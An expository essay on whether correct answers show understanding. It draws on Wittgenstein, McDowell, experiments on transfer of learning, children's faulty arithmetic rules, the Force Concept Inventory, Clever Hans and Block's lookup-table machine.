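The account of flight in this example also has a well-known fault. It implies that an aeroplane flying upside down, with the curved side of its wing underneath, should be pushed towards the ground. Stunt pilots can fly upside down because lift also depends on the angle at which the wing meets the air. A student who concluded from the account that they couldn't fly this way would be wrong, but she would have applied the account correctly and shown that she understood it. She could also understand it without believing it. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, adapts Jennifer Lackey's case of a creationist professor, Stella, who thinks the theory of evolution is false but teaches advanced seminars on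 it so well that her colleagues admire her grasp of how it fits together. It would be strange to deny that Stella understands the theory.

### Continuing a series of numbers

Ludwig Wittgenstein examines the relation between understanding and application in sections 143 to 155 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He describes a teacher training a pupil to write out the natural numbers. The pupil first copies them, perhaps with the teacher guiding his hand, and then has to go on alone. He may write the digits in a random order or make a systematic mistake, such as 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, but Wittgenstein notes that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of mistake. He then supposes that the pupil eventually continues the series as we do, and asks how far the pupil must get before we may say that he has mastered the system. He answers that we can't state a limit.

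Wittgenstein imagines an opponent who says that understanding a number series can't consist in continuing it to the hundredth number, or to any other. On this view, understanding is a state that produces the correct use, and writing the numbers only applies it. Wittgenstein asks what this state could be. It might be having a formula in mind, but a pupil can apply a formula in more than one way, so having it in mind doesn't settle whether he understands it. No finite stretch of numbers settles which rule he is following either, a point that Saul Kripke later developed into a general sceptical problem. Wittgenstein concludes that application is still a criterion of understanding.

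He then considers someone who watches another person write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says that he can go on. The formula n² + n − 1 may have occurred to him, he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or he may have just written 41 without thinking of anything in particular. None of these events is the understanding, since the formula might occur to someone who didn't understand it. The circumstances in which the formula occurs to him, such as his having learned algebra and used similar formulas before, justify him in saying that he understands.

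Wittgenstein distinguished a criterion from a symptom in the *Blue Book*, which he dictated to students in the 1930s. If doctors define angina, a disease of the throat, as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, then finding the bacillus is a criterion of angina. An inflamed throat is a symptom, which doctors have learned from experience to associate with angina. If correct application were a criterion of understanding in the same strict sense, a pupil who continued a number series correctly would understand it, and nothing his teacher learned afterwards could change that, not even that he had copied the numbers from his neighbour.

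Commentators such as Gordon Baker and Crispin Wright therefore explored the idea that criteria can be defeasible. On this reading, anyone who knows what "understand" means knows that correct application is good evidence of understanding, and doesn't have to learn this from experience, the way doctors learned about sore throats. Other facts can still defeat the evidence, such as the fact that the neighbour's notebook was open.

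John McDowell attacked this reading in *Criteria, Defeasibility, and Knowledge* (1982). Suppose that groaning is a criterion of pain, and that someone who is only pretending can meet it. If an observer has only the criterion to go on, then for all he knows, the other person is not in pain. McDowell argued that such an observer does not know that the person is in pain, even if the link between groaning and pain is part of the meaning of "pain". The objection was serious because philosophers had turned to criteria largely to explain how we can know about other people's minds.

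McDowell proposed instead that a successful pretender only appears to meet the criterion. Someone who observes real pain can see that the other person is in pain, while someone who observes a pretence sees only the appearance of pain. The two observers may be unable to tell their situations apart, but it doesn't follow that they have the same evidence.

On McDowell's reading, a pupil who copies from his neighbour never met the criterion, so there was nothing to defeat. His teacher can still be wrong about whether he met it. If she notices the open notebook, a defender of defeasible criteria will say that her evidence has lost its force, while McDowell will say that she may never have had that evidence. In both cases she should withdraw her conclusion and set the pupil another series, away from his neighbour. If the pupil has worked the numbers out for himself, McDowell's view allows her to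 know that he understands without first ruling out every way of cheating, but it gives her no method for telling that she is in this position.

### One answer and an ability

Even if understanding is an ability, giving one right answer isn't the same as having that ability, so on all these accounts a right answer is evidence of understanding but doesn't prove it. Sullivan points out that "able to" has two senses. A beginner who plays absent-mindedly with clay on a wheel may produce a vase, and can truthfully say afterwards that she was able to make one, but she doesn't have the ability to make vases. Similarly, a student who knows nothing about echoes can guess an order correctly.

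People sometimes fail at things they have the ability to do. Ernest Sosa, whose analysis Sullivan uses, distinguishes a person's skill from the shape she is in and from her situation. A sleeping potter still has her skill but is in no shape to use it, and a good driver may slide off an icy road. A biology student who hasn't slept, or who misreads "milliseconds", can get an easy question wrong even if she understands the lectures well. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove mention a person with tape over her mouth, who can't answer any questions but would if someone removed the tape.

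A series of right answers can also mislead, as the student's shortcut about echoes would. Gordon recounts Elgin's example of Meg, who comes from a small town in Kansas and is driving in New York City. Drivers may turn right at a red light in most of the United States, but not in New York City. Meg doesn't know this, but she waits at every red light because the traffic terrifies her. In Elgin's terms, she acts in accord with the rule but not on account of it. A passenger could watch her in traffic all afternoon without learning why she waits, and would learn more from seeing her at one red light on an empty street, where there is no traffic to frighten her.

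Defenders of ability accounts can find the difference without looking inside Meg's head. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove would look for it in what she would do at other times and places. They treat memorised answers the same way. Someone who has learned a script has an ability, but it is far too narrow to count as understanding, and a question outside the script will show how narrow it is. The student's shortcut gives her a wider ability than a script would, but it is still too narrow for the question about the dolphin.

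Someone then has to decide how wide a range of cases the ability must cover. Gordon, following Sosa, imagines a driver who has practised so long in Antarctica that she keeps a car on course on solid ice but swerves dangerously on dry roads. We don't call her a competent driver, because dry roads are where we want people to drive well. No similar convention settles which cases a student of echolocation must handle. A lecturer who cares only about bats might accept the shortcut, but one who taught the speed of sound as part of the account has a reason not to, since a student who can't say what happens when that speed changes has missed something she was taught. Sullivan limits the range, arguing that a person can understand why electrons behave as they do without being able to explain behaviour that physicists have only just discovered.

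## How new a case must be: experiments on transfer of learning

Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century, and their experiments can help a lecturer decide which new cases a student of echolocation should be able to handle. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, some researchers argue that evidence for transfer is very hard to find, others that transfer is everywhere, and others that the concept is unworkable. They disagree partly because they have called very different cases new.

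### Near and far

Kaminske, in *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer*, places learning, near transfer and far transfer on one scale of similarity, starting with people meeting the same problem again. But a problem can resemble the lesson in some ways and differ in others. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that researchers had been comparing "apples and oranges" and proposed nine dimensions for classifying a case.

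Three of the nine concern content. The learner may have learned a fixed procedure or a general principle. Researchers may look for a change in her speed, accuracy or choice of method. She may only have to carry out a procedure she is given, or she may also have to recall it and recognise that she needs it.

The other six concern context. The table applies them to the biology student and her rule for working out an object's distance from its echo.

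| Context | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A bat that the lecturer did not mention | A ship |
| Place | The lecture room | A friend's boat in fog |
| Time | Later the same day | Ten years later |
| Purpose | Passing a test | Avoiding a cliff |
| Company | Alone, as she studied | With a crew |
| Form | Written figures, as in her notes | A sound that she hears |

At the near end, the lecturer gives her an echo's delay and asks for the distance. At the far end, the skipper sounds the horn and she hears an echo four seconds later, but nobody mentions bats or asks her anything. If she realises that a cliff is nearly 700 metres away, she has used the same rule and arithmetic as in the lecture room.

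Most real cases resemble the original lesson in some ways and differ from it in others. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, gives the example of a student who learns some genetics in the autumn and then, over the winter break, discusses with a relative whether an expected baby will have brown eyes. The subject is almost the same and only a few weeks have passed, but the place, purpose and form are different.

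### Aiming at a target under water

One of the earliest experiments tested whether knowing a principle helps people with a new case. Charles Judd and a colleague, Scholckow, had fifth- and sixth-grade boys throw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves the water, which makes the target look higher than it is, so a dart aimed straight at it goes too far. The experimenters explained refraction fully to one group and left the other to learn by practice. In *The Relation of Special Training to General Intelligence* (1908), Judd reported that the two groups did about equally well when the target was under twelve inches of water. When the experimenters reduced the depth to four inches, the untaught boys made large and persistent errors, while the taught boys adjusted very quickly.

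Judd thought the theory had helped the boys see why they must not use the habit they had formed at twelve inches of water when the depth was four inches. The new depth could distinguish the habit from the principle because the two lead to different aims. *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (Pan and Rickard, 2018) describes a long-running debate between psychologists who think that transfer depends on what two tasks have in common and those who think that people transfer general principles. Judd's result supports the second view only weakly, since he did not report how many boys took part, what the explanation said, or any scores.

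In *Transfer of Training in Learning to Hit a Submerged Target* (1941), Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried the experiment again. They used an air gun instead of darts, which tended to bounce off the water and were hard to control. In a trial, 1,520 of 3,400 dart throws missed a target seven inches across from eight feet away, while the air gun almost never missed a smaller target from nearly twice as far. The difficulty of throwing darts accurately may also explain why Judd's two groups did equally well at first. A boy who can't throw straight will often miss even if he knows where to aim, so his misses are poor evidence about whether he understands refraction.

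Ninety boys of about fourteen took part in three groups of thirty. The first group received no explanation. The second read a short account of refraction, which each boy studied until he said he understood it. The third read the same account with one added sentence about depth: the deeper the water, the farther an object is from where it appears to be. The boys shot at a target under six inches of water, then under two. At each depth, the experimenters counted how many shots each boy took to begin a run of three hits.

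The boys' line of sight met the water at about 51 degrees from the vertical. Under water, the light from the target travelled at about 36 degrees from the vertical. If a shot goes straight on through the water, one aimed at the apparent bull's-eye lands beyond the real one by

depth × (tan 51° − tan 36°), or roughly half the depth.

Hendrickson and Schroeder put that at 3.1 inches at the first depth and 1.0 inch at the second. A shot had to land within 0.7 inches of the centre to count as a hit. A boy who aimed straight at the bull's-eye would therefore miss at both depths, and one who kept the correction he had learned at the six-inch depth would shoot about two inches short at the new depth.

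| Group | Average shots at six inches | Average shots at two inches |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.1 | 6.0 |
| Explanation | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Explanation with the sentence on depth | 7.7 | 4.6 |

Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded that knowing the theory helps transfer, but their averages don't clearly show this. The boys with the fullest explanation were 1.4 shots ahead of the untaught boys at both six inches and two inches. The theory therefore seems to have helped them with the whole task, but it is not clear that it gave them any extra help when the depth changed. All three groups improved by about three shots when it did, including the boys with no theory, who had presumably found out at six inches that they had to aim below the target. The differences between groups were also small compared with the spread within each group, and only one of the six was more than twice its standard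 error.

The second depth was newer to some boys than to others. Those who had read the extra sentence already knew which way the error would change, while the others had to work it out or discover it by missing. Nobody could have told from one boy's shooting which account, if any, he had read, because two untaught boys solved the first problem with their first shot and one boy in each of the taught groups needed twenty or more.

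### The general and the tumour

Every boy at the water tank could see that his problem was aiming, and the taught boys had just read about refraction. The student on the boat, however, has to think of bats by herself. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied how often people make that kind of connection on their own.

They used the psychologist Karl Duncker's radiation problem. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up to a destructive dose only where they meet.

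Some people first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, all mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the explosives. The general splits his army into small groups and sends one down each road so that they all arrive together.

In one experiment, people could look back at the story while they worked on the tumour problem, and were told it might give them hints. Of those who read the story, 76 per cent found at least part of the solution, compared with 8 per cent of those who had no story. A third group read about a general who divides his army in the same way, but to stage a parade that the whole country can see. Only 49 per cent of them found the solution. The general's manoeuvre was the same in both stories, so people must have been using the similarity between the problems as well as between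 the solutions.

Gick and Holyoak then tested whether people would use the fortress story without a hint. They presented it as part of a memory test, along with two irrelevant stories, and gave everyone the radiation problem after a short break. They told 12 people that one of the stories might help, and 11 solved it. They gave no hint to another 15, and only three solved it. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said that they had not thought of using the stories, so perhaps only one person in the group noticed the likeness unprompted. The researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, and both groups recalled about three quarters of the fortress story, so poor memory doesn't explain the difference.

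More people noticed the likeness when the researchers left out the two irrelevant stories. Without them, 43 per cent found the solution before any hint, and 76 per cent in total had found it after the hint. Pedone (2001) reports that typically about 10 per cent of people solve the problem with no story, about 30 per cent with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50 per cent after the hint. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* also found that people did significantly better with the hint than without it.

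People do sometimes notice a useful similarity without help. Christensen and Schunn (2005) reversed the usual order, so that people first failed to solve a puzzle and later saw a cue that resembled its solution. They did better after the cue than after irrelevant tasks, though nobody had told them of the connection. An unsolved problem may keep people alert to anything that would help. Gick and Holyoak had tried a similar order with the radiation problem and found no benefit, so the effect may depend on the puzzle or the cue.

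### Understanding without noticing

The 15 people without a hint remembered the story, and judging by the other group, about nine in ten of them could have used it. But it did not occur to most of them that a story about a general was relevant to a problem about a tumour.

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead warned teachers in *The Aims of Education* (1929) against "inert ideas", which pupils take in without using them, testing them or combining them in new ways. Psychologists now use the term inert knowledge for what a person can recall when asked but doesn't use when it would help. The term covers quite different cases. Feynman's students, who could recite Brewster's law but not apply it to the glare, seem not to have understood what they were reciting. Gick and Holyoak's participants needed only a one-sentence hint to use the relevant story, and the hint didn't identify which story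 that was.

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes competence, which is what a speaker knows of her language, from performance, which is what she does with it on a particular occasion, when she may be tired or distracted. A fluent speaker who loses her way in a long sentence still knows the grammar. Bauernschmidt compares using an analogy with remembering to do something one intended to do. If a woman walks past a postbox with a letter in her pocket, nobody concludes that she doesn't know how to post it.

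Further information can therefore undermine the evidence from a failed application, just as it can for a successful one. If the biology student hears the echo in the fog and thinks nothing of it, a friend may conclude that she never understood the lectures. But if she gives the distance as soon as someone says "bats", her earlier failure is no longer a good reason for his conclusion.

Gick and Holyoak's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose that everyone who read the fortress story understood it, and that people who don't understand it solve the radiation problem 8 per cent of the time, the same rate as people who had no story. Without the hint, people who understand the story are about 0.87 times as likely to fail as people who don't, so a failure should hardly change an observer's mind. With the hint, they are about 0.09 times as likely to fail, so a failure counts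 heavily against understanding. A success is also better evidence with the hint, because so many people who understand the story fail without it. They are about 11 times as likely to succeed as people who don't understand it when both get the hint, but only 2.5 times as likely when neither does. These ratios rest on small groups and are only illustrations, but they show that withholding a hint can make a question harder and also make it a worse test of understanding.

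An observer could excuse any failure by saying that the person had the competence but did not use it, so the competence needs separate evidence. Success after a hint is fairly good evidence, but the hint may teach as well as remind. Someone who knows that one of three stories contains the answer can compare each with the problem, and may see the general principle for the first time by doing so. *Transfer* describes later experiments in which Gick and Holyoak gave people the principle along with a story, or asked them to summarise the story, and neither helped them with the new problem. Reading several stories that differed on the surface did help. Many people who have read only one story may understand it well as a story about a fortress without having a principle they could recognise elsewhere.

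Noticing also depends partly on how well a person understands. *Transfer* cites research in which experts grouped physics problems by the principles needed to solve them, while novices grouped them by surface features. Feynman's examination candidate made a similar mistake when the tilted glass book made him think of a mirror. So a failure to notice is some evidence that a person's understanding is shallow, even if she can answer after a hint.

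Habits of study also affect whether students apply what they know. *Transfer* reports a study in which students thought of energy as central to chemistry but not to biology, and tended to discount it in their biology classes. Such a student may understand energy well but leave it out of an answer about cells because she thinks it belongs in another course.

### From bats to submarines

Many questions about new cases already contain a hint. Butler, in *Repeated testing produces superior transfer of learning relative to repeated studying*, had students read passages and tested them a week later. In one experiment, the test used new questions from other subjects. Van Eersel, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2016), in *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, repeated that experiment and quoted a question. The students had read that a bat judges an object's distance by the time its echo takes to return.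 The question included the hint that submarines use sonar "much like bats use echolocation", and the students had to explain how a submarine can tell that an object is moving towards it.

The echoes come back sooner and sooner. To work that out, a student has to use a rule about distance to draw a conclusion about changing distance, so the question is a reasonable test of whether she understands the rule, though not of whether she would have thought of bats on her own.

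In the repetition, 56 psychology students reread three passages three times each. For three other passages, they answered questions three times and saw the correct answer after each question. Half took the final test after five minutes and the other half after a week. After a week, students answered about 18 percentage points more of the new questions correctly on the passages they had practised with questions than on those they had reread. In a second experiment, van Eersel and colleagues had some students reread the passages and then see the key statements separately. Answering questions had a much smaller advantage over this kind of study. Much of the original benefit may therefore have come from seeing the relevant principles apart from the rest of the text, which would have made it easier to tell later which one to apply.

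Van Eersel and colleagues call this far transfer, because the subject has changed. *Transfer* describes a question from Butler's research that takes students from bats' wings to aeroplane wings as relatively near. It contrasts Butler's success with a failure by Wooldridge and colleagues, who tested transfer from one idea to another within the same textbook section on evolution. *Transfer* explains the failure by saying that these two ideas were farther apart. That is surprising for ideas from one section, and calling a case far because people failed on it does not explain why they failed. A simpler explanation is that knowing the first answer did not give the students what they needed for the second.

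Pan and Rickard's review of such experiments fits this explanation. They combined 192 results from 122 experiments, with 10,382 participants, in which people either practised by taking tests or restudied the material. On later questions that required transfer, those who had taken tests scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a normal curve, the typical person who had taken tests would outscore about two thirds of those who had restudied. The advantage was among the largest for questions that required people to apply what they had practised or draw inferences from it, and among the smallest for material they had read at the start but not practised.

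The figure of 0.40 compares two ways of studying, so it doesn't measure how often students will use what they understand. It may also be too high, because experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published. When Pan and Rickard corrected for this, they often found no transfer in experiments without the features that favour it, such as good results on the practice tests. Barnett and Ceci had already argued that a single figure for far transfer would be misguided, because it would average cases that differ in too many ways.

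### Choosing the question

Lecturers can easily ask for near transfer, and students can often supply it with little understanding. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in subjects such as statistics and computer programming often use one example problem as a guide to another. A beginner can follow the steps of an example without knowing why they work. Catrambone and Holyoak add that, without prompting, people make such connections much less often when the two problems come from different fields and don't look alike. A lecturer who counted only unprompted far transfer as understanding would therefore fail many students who do understand.

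A case less like the lectures isn't always a better test either. If the lecturer asked which of two cliffs was nearer to a boat, the student could answer with her shortcut, "the later the echo, the farther the object", even though the question has little to do with bats. The question about the moth, the tree and the fish is closer to the lectures, but her shortcut gives the wrong answer.

He can find out more by asking in stages, as Gick and Holyoak did when they gave the hint only after a first attempt. He might describe the boat in the fog and ask how the crew could work out the distance to the cliff. If the student has no idea, he can tell her that something in the course will help, and then name the lecture on echolocation. A student who answers at once has understood the rule and noticed the connection. One who answers only when he names the lecture probably understands the rule but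 might never have used it at sea. If she still can't answer, he has much better reason to doubt that she understands than he had when she first failed to answer.

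## Right answers from wrong rules, stored answers and cues

A student may fail on a new case despite understanding what her lecturer taught her, or succeed without understanding it. The biology student's shortcut, "the later the echo, the farther the object", is invented, but teachers and psychologists have recorded many real examples, some of the clearest in arithmetic.

### Taking the smaller digit from the larger

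A child learning to subtract in columns may decide that she should take the smaller digit from the larger in each column. For 85 − 32, she takes 2 from 5 and 3 from 8 and gets 53, which is right. For 85 − 37, she takes 5 from 7 and 3 from 8 and gets 52. She should have borrowed a ten from the 8 and taken 7 from 15, which would have given her the right answer, 48.

Her rule works whenever no digit in the top number is smaller than the one below it. She would get a hundred problems of that kind right, even with numbers she had never seen. When a problem needs borrowing, the rule always gives too large an answer. If only the units column needs it, her answer is too large by twice the difference between the units digits. In 85 − 37 those digits differ by 2, so her answer is 4 too high. A single problem with borrowing will therefore show that her rule is wrong, unless she makes a slip in applying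 it.

About 60 per cent of two-digit subtractions need no borrowing, excluding those with negative answers. A child with this rule would get five randomly chosen problems all right only about one time in twelve. But schools usually teach subtraction without borrowing first and set pages of it for practice, so a child can use the rule for some time before anyone notices.

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, treated such errors like bugs in a computer program. They represented subtraction as a network of small procedures, such as comparing two digits or borrowing from the next column. If a researcher replaces one of these with a faulty version, the network will produce the same wrong digits as a pupil who has that bug. Brown and Burton wanted to explain why a pupil makes a mistake, as well as to identify it. A teacher who marks 52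 wrong for 85 − 37 learns only that the child can't do that problem, but if the teacher also notices that she gives 34 for 61 − 35, the teacher can work out her rule and predict that she will give 44 for 72 − 36.

Brown and VanLehn report in *Repair Theory* that researchers used programs of this kind to analyse thousands of students' work and compile an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. Subtraction has at least 110 elementary bugs, which can combine into many more. Brown and VanLehn tried to predict which bugs would occur. They suggested that a pupil who reaches a step she can't carry out will patch the procedure so that she can keep going.

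Because there are so many bugs, a problem that exposes one may not expose another. Some pupils borrow correctly until they have to borrow from a zero. They then change the zero to a nine but forget to take one from the next column. These pupils get 85 − 37 right, but for 103 − 45 they write 158 instead of 58. A teacher who used 85 − 37 to check for the first bug would not detect this one.

### Benny's rules

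Pupils can keep faulty rules for a long time even in a course that tests them constantly. Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, describes his conversations with Benny, a twelve-year-old American who had learned mathematics since second grade through a programme called Individually Prescribed Instruction. Pupils worked through the material alone, an aide marked their answers against a key, and they had to score at least 80 per cent to move on. Benny was among the fastest in his class, and his teacher thought him one of her best pupils.

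To add or multiply decimals, Benny worked with whole numbers, then gave his answer as many decimal places as there were in the whole question. For 8 × .4 he got 3.2, and for .7 × .5 he got .35, both correct. For .3 + .4 he got .07, when the answer is .7. The rule works for multiplication because a tenth of a tenth is a hundredth, whereas adding tenths to tenths gives tenths. No exercise on multiplying decimals could have exposed his mistake, because his rule is the standard one for multiplication.

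His other rules were stranger. To turn a fraction into a decimal, he added the top number to the bottom number and then decided where to put the decimal point, so 5/10 became 1.5. He told Erlwanger that 4/11 and 11/4 were also both 1.5, and it didn't trouble him that they came out the same.

Benny's rules should have made him fail many of his tests. Erlwanger explains that when Benny scored below 80 per cent, he looked for the pattern in the correct answers and quickly changed his own to agree with the key. His passes were therefore partly evidence of his skill at matching the key. The pass mark would also have helped him. On a test of twenty questions, a pupil can get four wrong and still score 80 per cent, and those four may be the only ones on which his rule and the correct one give different answers.

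Benny had noticed that the aide marked 2/4 wrong if the answer key had 1/2, although the two are equal. He was right to object, but he concluded that answers that look different are often equal. He thought 2 + .8 was 1.0 and 2 + 8/10 was 2 8/10, and that either answer was acceptable for either question "no matter what the key says".

Erlwanger exposed Benny's rules by asking him to explain his answers and by asking the same question in two notations. He taught Benny twice a week for eight weeks and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny still gave .07 for .3 + .4, but he gave .7 for 3/10 + 4/10, explaining that the second question had no decimals in it. Measuring things seems to have unsettled him more. He was 157.5 centimetres tall and his friend was 145.5, and he knew that their heights added up to 303.0, but his rule gave 30.30, and he began trying to work out why.

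Benny's case shows that a pupil can get as far as he did without understanding the earlier work, which his teacher had assumed was impossible. One case can't show how common such pupils are, and Erlwanger asked for research on others.

### A thousand physics problems

A pupil may also follow the correct procedure without knowing why it works. If she has learned to borrow by rote, she will get every ordinary subtraction right, so more of them won't show that she doesn't understand borrowing, but subtracting times might. Taking 3 hours 37 minutes from 8 hours 15 minutes requires exchanging an hour for 60 minutes, which gives 4 hours 38 minutes. If she borrows as she would for 815 − 337, she will get 4 hours 78 minutes.

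Physics students can use formulas in a similar way. A student who reads that a car has a mass of 1,000 kilograms and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared can look for a formula containing mass and acceleration, find F = ma, and correctly give the force as 2,000 newtons. This works on many textbook exercises because they supply the quantities the formula needs. It doesn't help when someone asks whether a lorry that hits a small car pushes harder on the car than the car pushes on the lorry. By Newton's third law the two forces are equal, but many students choose the lorry because it is heavier.

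Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students who estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 physics problems, with an average of about 1,500. The students had little trouble with formulas or mathematics but still had many of the well-known difficulties with the basic concepts of mechanics. Kim and Pak found little correlation between the number of problems a student had solved and how well the student understood those concepts.

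The missing correlation is weaker evidence than the students' difficulties. The students guessed how many problems they had solved, and errors in those guesses would hide some of any real correlation. Even the least practised had solved about 300, so the first hundred problems might have taught them something and the next thousand very little. The students' difficulties show that someone can solve 1,500 problems without understanding the concepts.

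Calculation can help students understand if they stop to think about the result. *A Framework for Understanding the Impact of Integrating Conceptual and Quantitative Reasoning* (2025) reports that students in traditional courses often treat calculations as "plug-and-chug" exercises and conceptual questions as guesswork that has little to do with physics. It also describes a study in which students did better on conceptual problems after solving calculations with the same underlying structure. Many noticed the similarity and used their calculated answer to reach the conceptual one.

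### The Force Concept Inventory

The best-known test of these concepts is the Force Concept Inventory, a set of multiple-choice questions about force and motion that need no calculation. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992), in *Force Concept Inventory*, explain that each question makes the student choose between the Newtonian answer and common-sense alternatives, such as the idea that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. They report that most physics professors at first think the questions too trivial to be informative, then are shocked by how badly their own students do.

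Hake, in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, compared courses by their normalised gain, which is how much a class's average score rose divided by how much it could have risen:

gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

A class that goes from 40 to 70 per cent has a gain of 30/60, or 0.5. The table shows this gain for four of the groups that Hestenes and colleagues tested. Malcolm Wells, one of the test's designers, taught the last group using his own method, which included laboratory work and discussion but no lectures.

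| Group | Before the course | After the course | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona high schools, regular classes | 27% | 48% | 0.29 |
| Arizona high schools, honours classes | 33% | 56% | 0.34 |
| Arizona State University, regular course | 52% | 63% | 0.23 |
| Wells's honours class | 42% | 78% | 0.62 |

Each question has five options, so a student who guessed would average 20 per cent. Hestenes and colleagues regard about 80 per cent as the score at which a student thinks in Newtonian terms. None of the four groups averaged that much, and neither did students on a regular Harvard course, who scored 77 per cent at the end.

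Hake collected results from 62 courses with 6,542 students. The average gain was 0.23 in the 14 courses that relied mainly on lectures, and 0.48 in the 48 where students discussed problems and got immediate feedback. He acknowledged that his way of asking for results favoured outstanding courses, since teachers seldom report low gains. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (Von Korff, Archibeque and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in published results from about 45,000 students, although selective reporting could affect those too. In a typical lecture course, students corrected less than a quarter of their initial mistakes.

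These scores alone don't show that students can calculate without understanding. Hestenes and colleagues also gave their classes a problem-solving test, and the regular Arizona classes averaged only 32 per cent on it. But that test also required basic Newtonian concepts, and the researchers warn that students with only moderate scores on the Inventory may do well on conventional examinations. Kim and Pak's study is more direct evidence that students can calculate fluently but understand poorly.

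Students can also get the Inventory's questions right for the wrong reasons. Gregg Swackhamer interviewed 20 of Wells's students about their answers. Students who had the relevant Newtonian concept rarely chose a wrong answer, but students who lacked it chose the right one fairly often. In one question, a man and a boy pull a crate with ropes that run in different directions, and the student chooses the path it takes. The crate moves between the two ropes but closer to the man's, because the two forces add up and his is larger. A student can choose the same path because she thinks the man is winning a contest with the boy. Hestenes and colleagues had meant the question to test whether students could combine forces, but decided that it failed to do so.

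In *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2018), Yasuda, Mae and colleagues tried to measure the problem by adding subquestions that checked whether a right answer was a false positive. They tested 1,145 university students in Japan. In a related analysis, they reported that false positives on four of the Inventory's thirty questions accounted for about 10 per cent of a middling student's total score.

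A wrong answer on the Inventory is therefore stronger evidence of misunderstanding than a right answer is of understanding. Hake thought most physicists would accept a low score as a sign that a student does not understand basic mechanics, though they disagreed about what a high score showed. Hestenes and colleagues treat any score below about 80 per cent as an upper limit on how well a student understands.

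### A horse that watched its questioners

Faulty rules and formulas at least relate to the subject, but a learner who takes the answer from the questioner needs to know nothing about it. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse arithmetic. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof. He could answer new questions, and people other than von Osten could ask them. In 1904, a panel of 13 experts under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no evidence of trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*.

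The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Horse Journals reports that Hans was right 89 per cent of the time when von Osten knew the answer and was in view, but only 6 per cent of the time without that help. Pfungst found out why by watching the questioners closely. According to the Center for Inquiry (2013), a questioner stooped very slightly after asking the question, and Hans started to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner straightened up and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. In December 1904 the commission announced that Hans could not reason and that von Osten had trained him unintentionally.

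This method would work equally well for a sum, a date or the number of people in a room, so harder or more varied questions could not reveal it as long as the questioner knew the answers. A teacher testing a child's subtraction rule has to change the problem, but Pfungst could ask Hans the usual kinds of question and change only who knew the answer and who was in sight.

Pfungst also tried the horse's method himself. According to the podcast Skeptoid, he tapped out numbers with his hand until he saw a change in the other person's face. He succeeded with all but two of 25 people, and Hans could not read one of those two either. Pfungst's success showed that the cue was enough to produce right answers without any arithmetic. Their shared failure with one person is slight further evidence that Hans was using the same method.

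Von Osten wrote instead that Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for the person and refused to cooperate. That would explain Hans's failures with such questioners equally well as Pfungst's theory does. But it doesn't explain why Hans also generally failed when Pfungst fitted him with blinkers and he couldn't see the questioner, even if the questioner knew the answer.

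A student can take cues from an examiner in much the same way. If the biology student begins, "The fish is nearest..." and her lecturer frowns, she can change her answer before she finishes the sentence. The lecturer can prevent this by putting the question in writing, or by asking a colleague who doesn't know the answer to read it out.

### A machine that stores every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored answer to every question anyone might ask it. He considered the test proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of possible conversations is huge but finite. In Block's example, programmers write out and store every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible.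 When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on until the hour is over.

The machine would answer questions about bats, or anything else, as well as its programmers could. Block said that it had the intelligence of a toaster, because it only looks things up. He concluded that intelligence depends on how something produces its answers as well as on what the answers are.

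An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge could sensibly say any of 1,000 things at each turn, 30 turns would give 10⁹⁰ possible conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which an imaginary counterexample can refute. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who thinks understanding is only the ability to handle new cases. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, who hold that view, could say that the machine's ability is too narrow because it runs out after an hour, but Block could imagine a larger table that lasted a lifetime.

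The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used the same point about size to defend the Turing test. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he argued that no machine of realistic size could store enough conversations to pass a long enough test by looking up answers, so a machine that passes must be doing something more general. On this view, passing the test can be excellent evidence of intelligence, even though it does not guarantee intelligence by definition.

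Another reply, which Block accepted, is that the machine's answers show the intelligence of the programmers who wrote them. The machine is then like the student whose friend sends her the answers by phone. In both cases, whoever worked out the answers understood the subject, but the machine or student giving them may not.

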